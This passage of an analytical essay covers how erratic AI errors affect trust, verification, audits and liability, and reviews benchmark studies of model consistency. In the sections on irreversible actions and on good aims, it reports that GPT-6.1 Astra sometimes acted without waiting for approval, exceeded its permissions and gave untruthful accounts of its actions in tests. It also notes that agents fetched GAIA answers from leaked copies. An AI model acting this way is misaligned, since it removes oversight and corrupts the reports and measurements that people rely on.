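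In the decision example, every check carried the same penalty of 0.2, however many the user made. At this company, the reviewers' attention did not grow with the number of changes. A reviewer who gets twice as many changes in the same hours has to skip some or read faster, and she will probably miss more errors. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the extra load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Most of the reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests, and they described low-effort AI submissions from newcomers as part of the pressure.

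Yet He and colleagues found no sign that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. This counts against the view that human review was preventing a large number of errors. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the errors, or the human reviewers had never caught many. But the measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain, and the changes labeled as AI-written may have been safer to begin with. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but data from a single company with a generous budget for AI tools can't support much more.

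### Agreement that comes from shared errors

Automated review raises another difficulty if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the author. The 99 per cent figure for model B assumed a perfect checker, and extra tries improve a majority vote only to the extent that their errors are independent. Even a unanimous vote is hard to interpret. When five runs agree on a yes-or-no question, the answer is right about 88 per cent of the time if the runs come from B, but only 60 per cent of the time if they come from A, because A's runs always agree.

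Averaging the results of five independent runs divides the variance by five but leaves the bias unchanged. Consistent with this, Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers from real models reduced the erratic share of the error. The mistakes that a model makes every time remain, and because the same mistakes appear in every answer, the user gets no warning.

Faghih and colleagues tested a form of voting in their study of rewording. They compared the accuracy of each model's most common result across all wordings of a question with its accuracy on the original wording alone. Voting improved accuracy by more than one percentage point in only five of 52 comparisons, which covered 13 models and four sets of questions. Rewording a question doesn't give a model a fact it lacks. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3 per cent with the original wording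 and 38.4 per cent with voting.

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, however, because the models usually did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7 per cent over all wordings of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Voting raised this to 93.6 per cent, almost matching the model's 94.0 per cent on the original wordings. Ordinary users don't write the way benchmark questions are written, so voting could help them more than the 52 comparisons suggest. The models are also old now, and newer ones may differ.

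A model can also check its own work, for example when a coding agent reviews the changes it has just made. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models judged their outputs by the same understanding that produced them. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered the rewritten question. Some models answered the original question correctly and rewrote it successfully, but failed to choose "none of the above". Consistency varied widely between models, and their accuracy on the original questions didn't explain the differences.

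More consistent models may not be safer reviewers of their own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for benchmark accuracy. The study covered only ten models and one field, so the result may not hold generally, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. A plausible explanation is that a model that consistently misjudges which symptoms are urgent will make the same error when it writes advice and when it reviews it, so the advice will pass.

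Using a different model as the reviewer should help if it makes different mistakes, but the identical wrong answers in the genetics study showed that this isn't guaranteed. Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. If a question has only one right answer and two models give different ones, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to check by some other means.

### Actions that cannot be undone

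Trying again is safe only if a wrong attempt does no harm until someone accepts it. This is true of a proof or a draft program, which the user can throw away. It is mostly true of a change to a company's code, which engineers can reverse, although they can't recall customer data it has already leaked. It isn't true of an agent that sends an email, deletes a database or pays a refund. If model B made five attempts at one refund, it would pay the customer five times instead of once, and on average two of those payments would be the wrong amount.

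The decision example also changes if a wrong output causes a loss of 10 as soon as the model produces it. Accepting everything still yields −0.1, but checking everything now yields −0.3, because each check subtracts 0.2 and comes too late to prevent the loss. A late check may still help limit further damage or improve the model, but it can't make that task safe.

The obvious remedy is to have a person or a program check what an agent drafts, such as an email or a command to delete records, before anything is sent or run. The agent can then make any number of attempts. It can also test commands on a copy of the database, though a command that is harmless on the copy may harm the original if the data have since changed.

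To use this remedy, a firm has to know which actions are irreversible before the agent takes them. This requires some foresight, but it is often much easier than foreseeing errors. For example, a firm can know that deleting records without a backup is permanent even if it can't tell whether the agent will choose the wrong records. The agent must also wait for approval, which GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to do in OpenAI's tests. A firm can guard against this by withholding the passwords and payment rights the agent would need until someone has checked the action.

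## The view that trust rests on motives, developers and institutions

When people can't check a colleague's work or predict his mistakes, they may still trust him because they think he means well or keeps his promises. Many philosophers hold that competence and predictability are reasons to rely on something, but that trust also centrally involves an expectation about motives or commitments. Some of them conclude that people can rely on a language model but can't trust it. Others look to the company that built the model, or to the bodies that oversee the company, for assurance that the model can't provide. If these can provide it, a user might have grounds for relying on an erratic model even when its answers are too hard to check.

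### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier's 1986 essay shaped the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, she held that people who trust someone can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on someone can only be disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours in Königsberg, for example, supposedly planned part of their day around his punctual walks. If he had stayed at home one day, he would have upset their plans but not betrayed them. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, notes that philosophers since Baier have used this example to show that people can rely on someone without trusting him. Because Kant was so predictable, the example also supports Mayer and colleagues' point that predictability isn't enough for trust.

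Baier thought that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill, and Karen Jones similarly placed optimism about the other person's goodwill at the centre of trust. Richard Holton objected that a confidence trickster relies on his victims' goodwill without trusting them, and *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) repeats the objection. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains her account with the example of a man who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to count on the leftovers, but he never committed to providing them, so she has no reason to feel betrayed when he finishes his meal.

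Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives a case in which reliance is justified and trust is not. A tax adviser is careless, but his boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows both facts has good reason to rely on him, though she doesn't trust him. Pritchard adds that an informant deserves trust only if he believes what he says. Generative AI can't meet this condition, he argues, because it doesn't understand its own output and so doesn't believe it. (He acknowledges that some researchers disagree about the understanding.)

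Premises like these imply that people can rely on AI but not trust it, a claim Ferrario attributes to Mark Ryan and Joshua Hatherley, among others. Their opponents think the premises fit only trust between people. C. Thi Nguyen holds that trusting something means relying on it without questioning whether it will come through, as a climber can with a rope. For Ferrario, trust measures how efficiently someone relies on a system, and it is high when she gets good results with little monitoring. Viehoff points out that the stricter accounts also make it hard to make sense of *distrusting* a machine. If only beings with motives can earn trust or distrust, the engineer speaks loosely when she says she distrusts her assistant on large trusses, though her statement seems sensible.

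The dispute over the word matters less to her than the fact that nearly everyone on both sides treats reliance as part of trust. The cautious-sounding advice to rely on a model but not trust it assumes that the reliance is justified, which is the very thing in doubt when the model is erratic. Nguyen's kind of trust has the same problem. *Caveat Usor*, a 2023 conference abstract, accepts his account for AI but adds that users should stay vigilant, ready to start questioning a system when it shows signs of malfunction. But when a model gives a wrong force in a truss and the figure looks right, even a vigilant user sees no sign of malfunction.

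### Trusting an assistant and its developer

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that the "reliance only" position has a weakness, because they take reliability to mean predictability, which AI systems often lack. These systems are complex and opaque, and they learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, so they can act in ways that neither users nor developers intended. But uncertainty is also a normal part of trust, since nobody needs to trust a person whose conduct is already certain. Manzini and colleagues therefore think that the concept of trust can apply to AI without anyone having to pretend that a machine has motives.

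Uncertainty can show only that the question of trust arises. A gambler is uncertain how a die will fall, and that gives him no reason to trust it. Manzini and colleagues don't claim otherwise, because they set separate conditions for when trust is justified:

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It fits the user's values and interests |
| Developer | It has the skill to build a capable assistant | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one |

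Alignment here combines the benevolence and integrity that Mayer and colleagues looked for in people. The conditions can fail separately. A developer with good intentions might train a medical assistant on a forum where amateurs swap advice, and it would then give convincing but dangerous answers. A travel assistant might work as designed and still favour hotels that have paid its developer, while its user considers it a helpful friend.

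Stability has no clear place in the table. If "can do what it is supposed to do" means sometimes succeeding, then model B, which solves each truss problem 60 per cent of the time, meets the condition. If it means always succeeding, hardly any system does. To apply the scheme, a user would have to specify how often the assistant must succeed, and under what changes of wording.

Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels to determine whether the conditions hold. At the design level, they say developers should study how to make assistants safe, test them throughout development and monitor them after release. Developers should also investigate how people use assistants, since a friendly manner or inflated advertising can make an assistant seem more capable than it is. Manzini and colleagues don't think this work is enough, because large models can behave in ways their developers didn't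 expect, nobody can foresee every use, and assistants may handle sensitive personal data.

They therefore also look at the developer's organisation. A developer can publish the principles it will follow, set up internal review, and have a team independent of the model's builders look for faults. It can also make claims about its models that are precise enough for others to prove wrong. But companies have commercial goals that may conflict with users' interests, and they may have legitimate reasons to keep some safety information secret. The field also lacks settled standards, so a company may adopt a practice before anyone knows whether it works. All six researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which makes their admission about commercial goals more persuasive, because it did little to help their employer.

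The remaining level is governance by third parties, such as regulators, auditors, standards bodies and professional associations. They can check that a company's monitoring is genuine, hold the company to account and give users a way to seek redress. Manzini and colleagues warn of a "many hands" problem, in which one company builds the model, another builds the assistant, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a failure.

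Most of this evidence makes trust less necessary. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge this, and they borrow the term "confidence", or assured reliance, for what can replace it. A hospital patient may know nothing about her doctor's motives, but she can rely on the certificates, professional rules and laws that govern his work. They add that such evidence can only signal an assistant's trustworthiness, because some uncertainty will remain.

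### Judging a chatbot as a source

Users might need less outside evidence if they could judge an assistant's answers the way they judge other sources. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five ways people decide whether to believe what they read online, and he thinks all of them fail or work less well for chatbots.

People often accept a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of what people say and no separate model of the world. He considers a counterexample in which researchers trained a network only on records of the board game Othello, and it developed an internal picture of the board. He replies that a chatbot has also learned from gossip about the game and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which may affect the move it suggests.

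People also use writing style to judge whom to trust, since someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics. Style isn't a reliable sign of knowledge in chatbots, because they learn to imitate expert prose whether or not the content is right. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue that the ease of the conversation makes this worse, because it encourages trust while the hidden training data and workings make it hard for users to tell how much trust is appropriate. Magnus says that readers can still reject an absurd claim, but have little reason to believe a plausible one when the chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions.

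Another method is to ask a source about things one already knows and, if it does well, to believe it about the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, though it has nothing to do with stated confidence. It works for ordinary sources because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, its answers could be quite good, but they were often terrible when he asked about an obscure, closely related thesis. The last method is to compare several sources, but consulting one chatbot several times adds little. A reader who also consults good traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

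Magnus also doubts that anyone can state a success rate for chatbots. The rate would differ between products, change whenever a company adjusted its model, and depend on the topic and the phrasing of the question.

Magnus's examples come from 2023 and ChatGPT 3.5, and some of the difficulties have since eased. When an assistant retrieves a document and links to it, the reader can check the answer against the source. His doubt about success rates is right for chatbots in general but too strong for a particular model on a particular kind of task. Forecasters trained by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predicted such rates quite accurately, even on new benchmarks. Testing on known cases can also work when failures follow a pattern that the user can recognise. If the engineer's assistant fails only on trusses with more than six supports, she can learn a good deal about how it handles small trusses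 by trying it on a few. The tests mislead her if the assistant starts failing at a point she has no reason to expect, so Magnus's argument is strongest where users can't foresee failures.

Readers of a good encyclopedia can predict that an entry will be accurate even when it tells them something they didn't expect. Surprising content therefore doesn't cause the difficulty, though the Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* calls chatbots unpredictable because they can tell people new and surprising things.

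### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Pritchard grants that generative AI is usually accurate, but he thinks people shouldn't trust it even in the way they trust an object. His reason is that a source must be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but has a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail on every jump. No sensible person would trust it. Similarly, long odds don't let the owner of a lottery ticket *know* that it has lost, but a report in a respected newspaper does, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers.

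In Pritchard's view, generative AI resembles the flawed parachute. It is designed to produce the sort of answer an expert would give, whether or not that answer is true, so it can easily produce a falsehood. On this view, people can never gain knowledge simply by believing its answers, but they can gain it with the AI's help if they check the answers independently.

Safety in this sense is close to stability. The engineer's assistant solved the truss problem on the first day, but it would have failed if she had swapped two sentences, so its correct answer could easily have been wrong. Pritchard's argument therefore gives a philosophical reason to test models with several wordings of each question.

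Pritchard's argument doesn't establish that all generative AI is unsafe. A thermometer is also indifferent to truth, yet a good one could not easily be wrong, so indifference to truth doesn't by itself make a source unsafe. Whether a small change would make a model's answer wrong depends on the model and the task. A system that solves every small truss problem, however it is worded, is safe for small trusses even if it fails on other problems. Pritchard's evidence is mostly that models invent facts and withdraw them when challenged, which shows that they are unsafe on some questions.

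He also holds that reliance is appropriate only when success is safe, which seems too strict. The patient is right to take the migraine drug even though it could easily fail. Safety may be necessary for knowing that an answer is right, but not always for acting on it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify trust in an AI system that nobody can explain. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that a sound inductive basis can justify such trust. Fan had objected that the systems' opacity rules this out. Baron's claim is plausible, since doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked. For a language model, much depends on whether the inductive basis is sound. A record of single attempts at neatly worded questions, collected before the latest update, is a poor guide to how the updated model will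 handle a customer's clumsily worded question.

### What good aims and honesty can do

Goodwill and commitment help people rely on each other partly because they make conduct steadier. An engineer who has promised a safe bridge will recheck her figures when she is tired and ask for help when she is unsure. Her motive makes her work more consistent, but only as far as she can notice and correct her lapses. Similarly, patients would have reason to avoid a surgeon with a tremor, however kind the surgeon was.

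A model's alignment is like the surgeon's kindness in this respect. Even if model B were perfectly aligned with the engineer's interests, it would still fail 40 per cent of the time. Developers could help her by training it to recheck its work or flag uncertain answers, but the help would come from those behaviours, which she can test without deciding whether the model has motives.

Alignment would limit the damage from an agent's random mistakes and make them easier to find, but would not prevent them. An aligned agent would stay within its permissions and report truthfully what it had done, which GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes failed to do in OpenAI's tests.

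The developer's honesty has a similar limit, because a company can pass on only what it knows. If it has run each test problem only once, it can truthfully report a score but not how much the results vary. Running each problem 30 times in several wordings would let it report that variation too, though its problems may still differ from the user's. OpenAI's warning that some of its mathematical manuscripts might contain errors was honest and correct, but readers still had to find out which ones did.

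According to Viehoff, Philip Nickel holds that people can trust a diagnostic system to do its job while blaming its designer for any failure. This account explains whom a patient may reasonably resent, but it doesn't help her decide beforehand whether to accept the diagnosis.

### Relying on someone else's measurements

Outside assurance can do more, because it can supply measurements that users cannot make themselves. Suppose the engineer wants to be fairly sure that an assistant fails on fewer than 1 per cent of her problems. She would need to test it on about 300 problems with known answers and see no failures, because a system that failed on exactly 1 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of solving 299 independent problems in a row. She would also need to repeat the test after each update. Few users could do this, but an auditor could run each test once for thousands of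 them.

A user who relies on such an audit is like Pritchard's client, who relies on the careless tax adviser because the adviser's boss audits him. But the boss may correct a tax return before it reaches the client, whereas an auditor doesn't see the answers the model gives after certification. The audit gives the user a known success rate, but she learns which tasks to avoid only if the auditor has looked for groups of tasks on which the model does badly. To be useful for an erratic model, the audit must also cover repeated runs and different wordings, and apply to the version she is using. A certificate that the developer has an ethics charter and a review board could be accurate without showing her how much the model's answers vary.

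Liability differs because it changes who pays for a failure. In the earlier decision example, the model was right 90 per cent of the time, but accepting every answer unchecked was worth −0.1 per task because each wrong answer cost the user 10. If the supplier had to pay her 8 for each error, accepting every answer would be worth 0.7 per task to her, and she could reasonably use the model without checking it.

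But the errors would be just as frequent, and the supplier would now lose an average of 0.8 per task. If it added 0.8 to its price, she would be back at −0.1. Liability improves the arrangement overall only if it leads the supplier to reduce the errors or to keep the model away from tasks where it fails. It might do so, because it places the cost on the party best able to measure the model.

Erratic behaviour also makes liability harder to enforce. An investigator can often reproduce a failure caused by a faulty part in an ordinary machine. The engineer's assistant may give a wrong force, then the right one when she runs the same problem again, and the supplier can suggest that she entered the problem wrongly the first time. She therefore needs a record of the exact input, the operator's added instructions, the model version and the answer. If different companies supplied the model and the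 assistant, each may hold only part of that record. Compensation can also justify her reliance only when money can make good the loss, as it can for a delayed invoice but not for a collapsed bridge.

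## Do models become less erratic as they become more capable?

Audits, guarantees and careful checking would matter less if models became steadier as they improved. People who disagree about whether this is happening often mean different things by "less erratic". Some mean that errors become rarer. Others mean that a smaller share of the remaining errors is erratic, so a model that fails a task will usually fail it again. Still others mean that users can foresee more of the errors. A model can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another.

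### The same task, run again

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In the second, τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. They planned to run every task five times and to test the agents with five paraphrases of each task, simulated tool failures and altered data formats.

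They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, which they score by averaging consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Three of the models show the pattern. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers a small model from the start of the period, and its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover two much newer ones. Princeton's *Benchmark* has the GAIA scores.

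| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
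| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 17 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku to 71 per cent for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Reliability lagged behind accuracy, but by less than these raw numbers suggest. Reliability could rise by at most 0.31 from Claude 3 Haiku's score, and GPT-5.5 achieved about half of that gain, while the error rate fell by about two-thirds.

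The overall score also doesn't show which of its components improved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it rose by 0.07 on GAIA, almost entirely because GPT-5.5 was much more robust to failing tools and reworded instructions. Consistency over repeated runs contributed less than 0.01. On τ-bench, most of the gain came from better confidence ratings.

The differences in outcome consistency on τ-bench are smaller than they look, and far too small to establish a trend. The published figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the planned five. For instance, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs per task, the outcome consistency scores imply that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven.

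But seven mixed tasks mean something different for a model that usually fails than five do for a model that usually succeeds. Suppose a user sees GPT-5.5 solve a τ-bench task and runs it again. On a mixed task, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs of a randomly chosen task disagree about 13 per cent of the time. In half of those cases, or 6.4 per cent, the success comes first. Since 79.5 per cent of all runs succeed, a success is followed by a failure about 8 per cent of the time and by another success about 92 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the other models gives the following figures. (The GAIA figures assume five runs per task.)

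| Benchmark and model | Two runs differ | A success is repeated | A failed task succeeds on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku | 18% | 56% | 11% |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.2 | 15% | 87% | 19% |
| τ-bench, GPT-5.5 | 13% | 92% | 31% |
| GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| GAIA, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 60% | 20% |
| GAIA, GPT-5.5 | 25% | 80% | 34% |

Claude 3 Haiku is highly consistent mostly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. When it did solve a task, its chance of solving it again was not much better than even. The engineer who watches an assistant solve a truss problem wants to know how strongly that success suggests the assistant would solve it again. On both benchmarks, a success is stronger evidence of this with GPT-5.5 than with the older models.

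The last column is each model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variation between runs. When a result is either right or wrong, this share equals the chance that a failed task succeeds on a second try. It rose with each newer model on both benchmarks. GPT-5.5 makes far fewer errors than Claude 3 Haiku, but a larger share of its errors is erratic. This helps users who have a good way to check results, because a rerun is more likely to help, but it is a drawback for anyone trying to learn which tasks to avoid.

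GPT-5.5 is not the most consistent of the capable models. The four most accurate agents on GAIA vary less between runs than weaker agents do, but their failures are not noticeably more consistent. These four agents had accuracies of 68.5 to 79.2 per cent and outcome consistencies of 0.83 or 0.84. By the same arithmetic, two of their runs would differ about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 16 per cent for the three agents with accuracy near one half. About 16 to 24 per cent of the top agents' failures would succeed on a rerun, compared with 16 to 18 per cent for the other three.

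Rabanser and colleagues report that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation, which fits Claude 3 Haiku, is that a weak model consistently fails the many tasks it can't solve. The two explanations predict different results on tasks that small and large models can both sometimes solve. If the number of solution paths is the cause, large models should be less consistent on those tasks too.

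Some consistency figures in this study's preprint were wrong because the formula gave a task zero whenever its runs were not unanimous, so one failure in five runs counted as badly as an even split. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses a corrected formula. The team also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA from a file that came with each task or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both. An agent that looks up the answer will be both accurate and consistent, so the leak could have inflated either score.

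Faulty answer keys don't seem to explain the variation. When the team dropped the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks, accuracy and calibration improved, but consistency didn't reliably improve. A more serious limitation is that they used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, for each benchmark. A scaffold that made agents plan or recheck their work might make the same models more consistent. But agents run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

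### The same question, reworded

The study by Faghih and colleagues isolates the effect of size better, because six of its 13 models belong to one family, Qwen 3, and differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Across all 13 models, average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and the gap was never more than 7.3 points. Results on individual questions varied much more. For up to 23 per cent of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings, and up to 47 per cent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

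The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has the highest values on both measures. The larger models did much better, as their results on the GSM8K school mathematics problems show.

| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Original result differs from most common result | Paraphrase sets with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 63% | 18% | 48% |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 83% | 11% | 32% |
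| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 91% | 6% | 23% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 93% | 5% | 21% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 95% | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 94% | 4% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 3% | 15% |

This is good evidence that more capable models are less sensitive to wording, at least on problems of this kind. More accurate models also generally got a larger share of questions right on every wording, and the Qwen models became more accurate and more stable when they wrote out long reasoning first. Faghih and colleagues found that the gap between success on at least one wording and success on every wording tends to be widest for moderately accurate models and narrower for strong ones.

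However, the improvement slows at the bottom of the table. GPT-4.1 was right on 94 per cent of the original problems but had conflicting results on 15 per cent of the sets, so it solved only between 79 and 85 per cent of the problems on every wording. The three strongest models in the table all had conflicts on 15 to 17 per cent of sets. They may share a real weakness, or some of the paraphrases may have changed a problem's meaning. Telling whether models can still improve here would require hand-checked paraphrases.

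From the smallest Qwen model to GPT-4.1, the share of sets with conflicts fell by about two-thirds, and the average error rate over all wordings fell by about three-quarters. So on these problems, too, errors fell at least as fast as conflicts.

On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the most stable model was one of the least useful. LLaMA-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had conflicting results on only 4 per cent of the sets, but it answered only 1 per cent of the questions correctly and nearly always declined to answer. GPT-4.1 answered 38 per cent correctly and had conflicting results on 30 per cent of the sets. A model has to know some of the answers before it can give them inconsistently, so stability can fall at first as a model improves from a very low level.

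The agent study found a similar improvement on GAIA. When the instructions were paraphrased, Claude 3 Haiku kept 66 per cent of its original accuracy, GPT-5.2 kept 73 per cent and GPT-5.5 kept 91 per cent. On τ-bench, most of the newest models lost little or no accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think the results differ because GAIA gives an agent more freedom. A slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on that search. On τ-bench, a request leads to one of only a few valid actions, however the customer phrases it. An assistant that seems robust in a structured job may therefore be less robust in an open-ended one.

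Faghih and colleagues tested no models released after spring 2025, when GPT-4.1 appeared. Their figures can show how stability grew with capability up to then, but not how often a model from late 2026 changes its answer.

### Hard questions and long reasoning

Hägele and colleagues measured the share of models' errors that is erratic. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen 3 family, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, and software problems in which an agent had to repair real code.

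They first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them and divided them into groups of equal size. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning for every model and type of task. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this result. To account for that, they also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into a half with longer reasoning and a half with shorter reasoning. The longer half was much more incoherent but about equally accurate.

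The comparison can't establish that long reasoning makes models erratic. A model may write more because it has made a mistake and is trying several ways to recover, in which case the confusion causes the length. An experiment with reasoning budgets, the settings that tell a model to think more or less, supports this caution. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. There is therefore little reason to expect more erratic answers from asking a model to think more, but an unusually long attempt at a familiar kind of problem may be a sign of trouble.

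To test the effect of size, the team compared Qwen 3 models on general knowledge questions, using the reasoning length of the largest model as a measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and the improvement was fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. This happened because steady mistakes fell at a similar rate at every level of difficulty, while erratic ones fell much more slowly on hard questions.

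A toy experiment gave the same result more clearly. Hägele and colleagues trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their steady error shrank faster than their erratic error. They interpret this to mean that models learn the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps. The experiment is well controlled, but it involves a single artificial task, so it mainly shows that such a pattern is possible.

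They infer that when very capable systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they add that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, its erratic errors and its departures from that objective may both shrink as it improves, leaving the steady error in the objective itself. Their tasks had clear right answers, so they could not test this.

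On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen models were still the better choice because they were wrong less often. But the finding is evidence against the hope that, as models improve, their remaining failures will become a fixed set that users can learn. Chakrabarti found that larger models deteriorate more over a long answer, which also suggests that length is a particular difficulty.

### Whether the warnings improve

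Even if the remaining errors are erratic, models might become better at flagging them. In the agent study, calibration clearly improved. Claude 3 Haiku was badly overconfident on both benchmarks, while GPT-5.5's average confidence was fairly close to its actual success rate. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the newest models, tended to be underconfident on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately worked on calibration but can't confirm it.

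Discrimination, which users need to pick out bad answers, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Given one task it had solved and one it had failed, GPT-5.5 rated the solved one higher 72 per cent of the time on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku did so 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 76 per cent, Claude 3 Haiku 73 and GPT-5.2 80. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly but had the lowest discrimination of all 15 agents, at 57 per cent.

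Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to judge on τ-bench because the simulated customer reacts to what the agent does. GAIA questions give no such feedback. Developers may also eliminate the most noticeable failures first, such as a page that would not load, which could leave a better model with the failures that look most like successes. Outside forecasts were also worse for o1 than for the less accurate GPT-4o.

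The newer model may still be the better choice despite its poorer warnings. Suppose a user accepted only the half of GPT-5.2's GAIA answers with the highest confidence ratings. About 53 per cent of those answers would be right, assuming the ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The most accurate agent would be right 79 per cent of the time without any filtering. Good warnings can't make up for such a large difference in competence. They matter more when two models are about equally accurate, or when a single undetected error would do serious harm.

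### Newer systems

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. For each model, it estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Suppose these are four hours and one hour. If the next model doubles both, it will complete two-hour tasks as dependably as the earlier model completed one-hour tasks. But the range of lengths at which it succeeds between 50 and 80 per cent of the time will have widened from three hours to six. Users who keep giving the agent the same work will find it steadier, but those who give it longer work as it improves may notice no change.

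The gap between the two lengths measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. It is little evidence of whether failures are erratic, because an agent that always solved the same half of the longer tasks would get the same figure as one that solved each of them half the time.

Scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, raise a different difficulty because they vary with the test setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on a set of interactive puzzles under the foundation's standard setup, and 99.9 per cent under another setup with features that OpenAI designed to help the model manage its context. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference does not reflect an improvement in the model.

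The software around a model is a relevant part of the system, so a score describes the model and its setup together. The gap between the two scores is therefore not the kind of instability in the example of the engineer's reworded truss. Results can vary very little between runs at 99.9 per cent, but a great deal at 62.7 per cent. Someone who read the higher score and then used the model through different software could be wrong about both its competence and its stability. Neither score shows how often GPT-6 Astra would repeat a result in ordinary work, and the agent study covers only older models, the newest of which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

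### Measurements that would settle the rest

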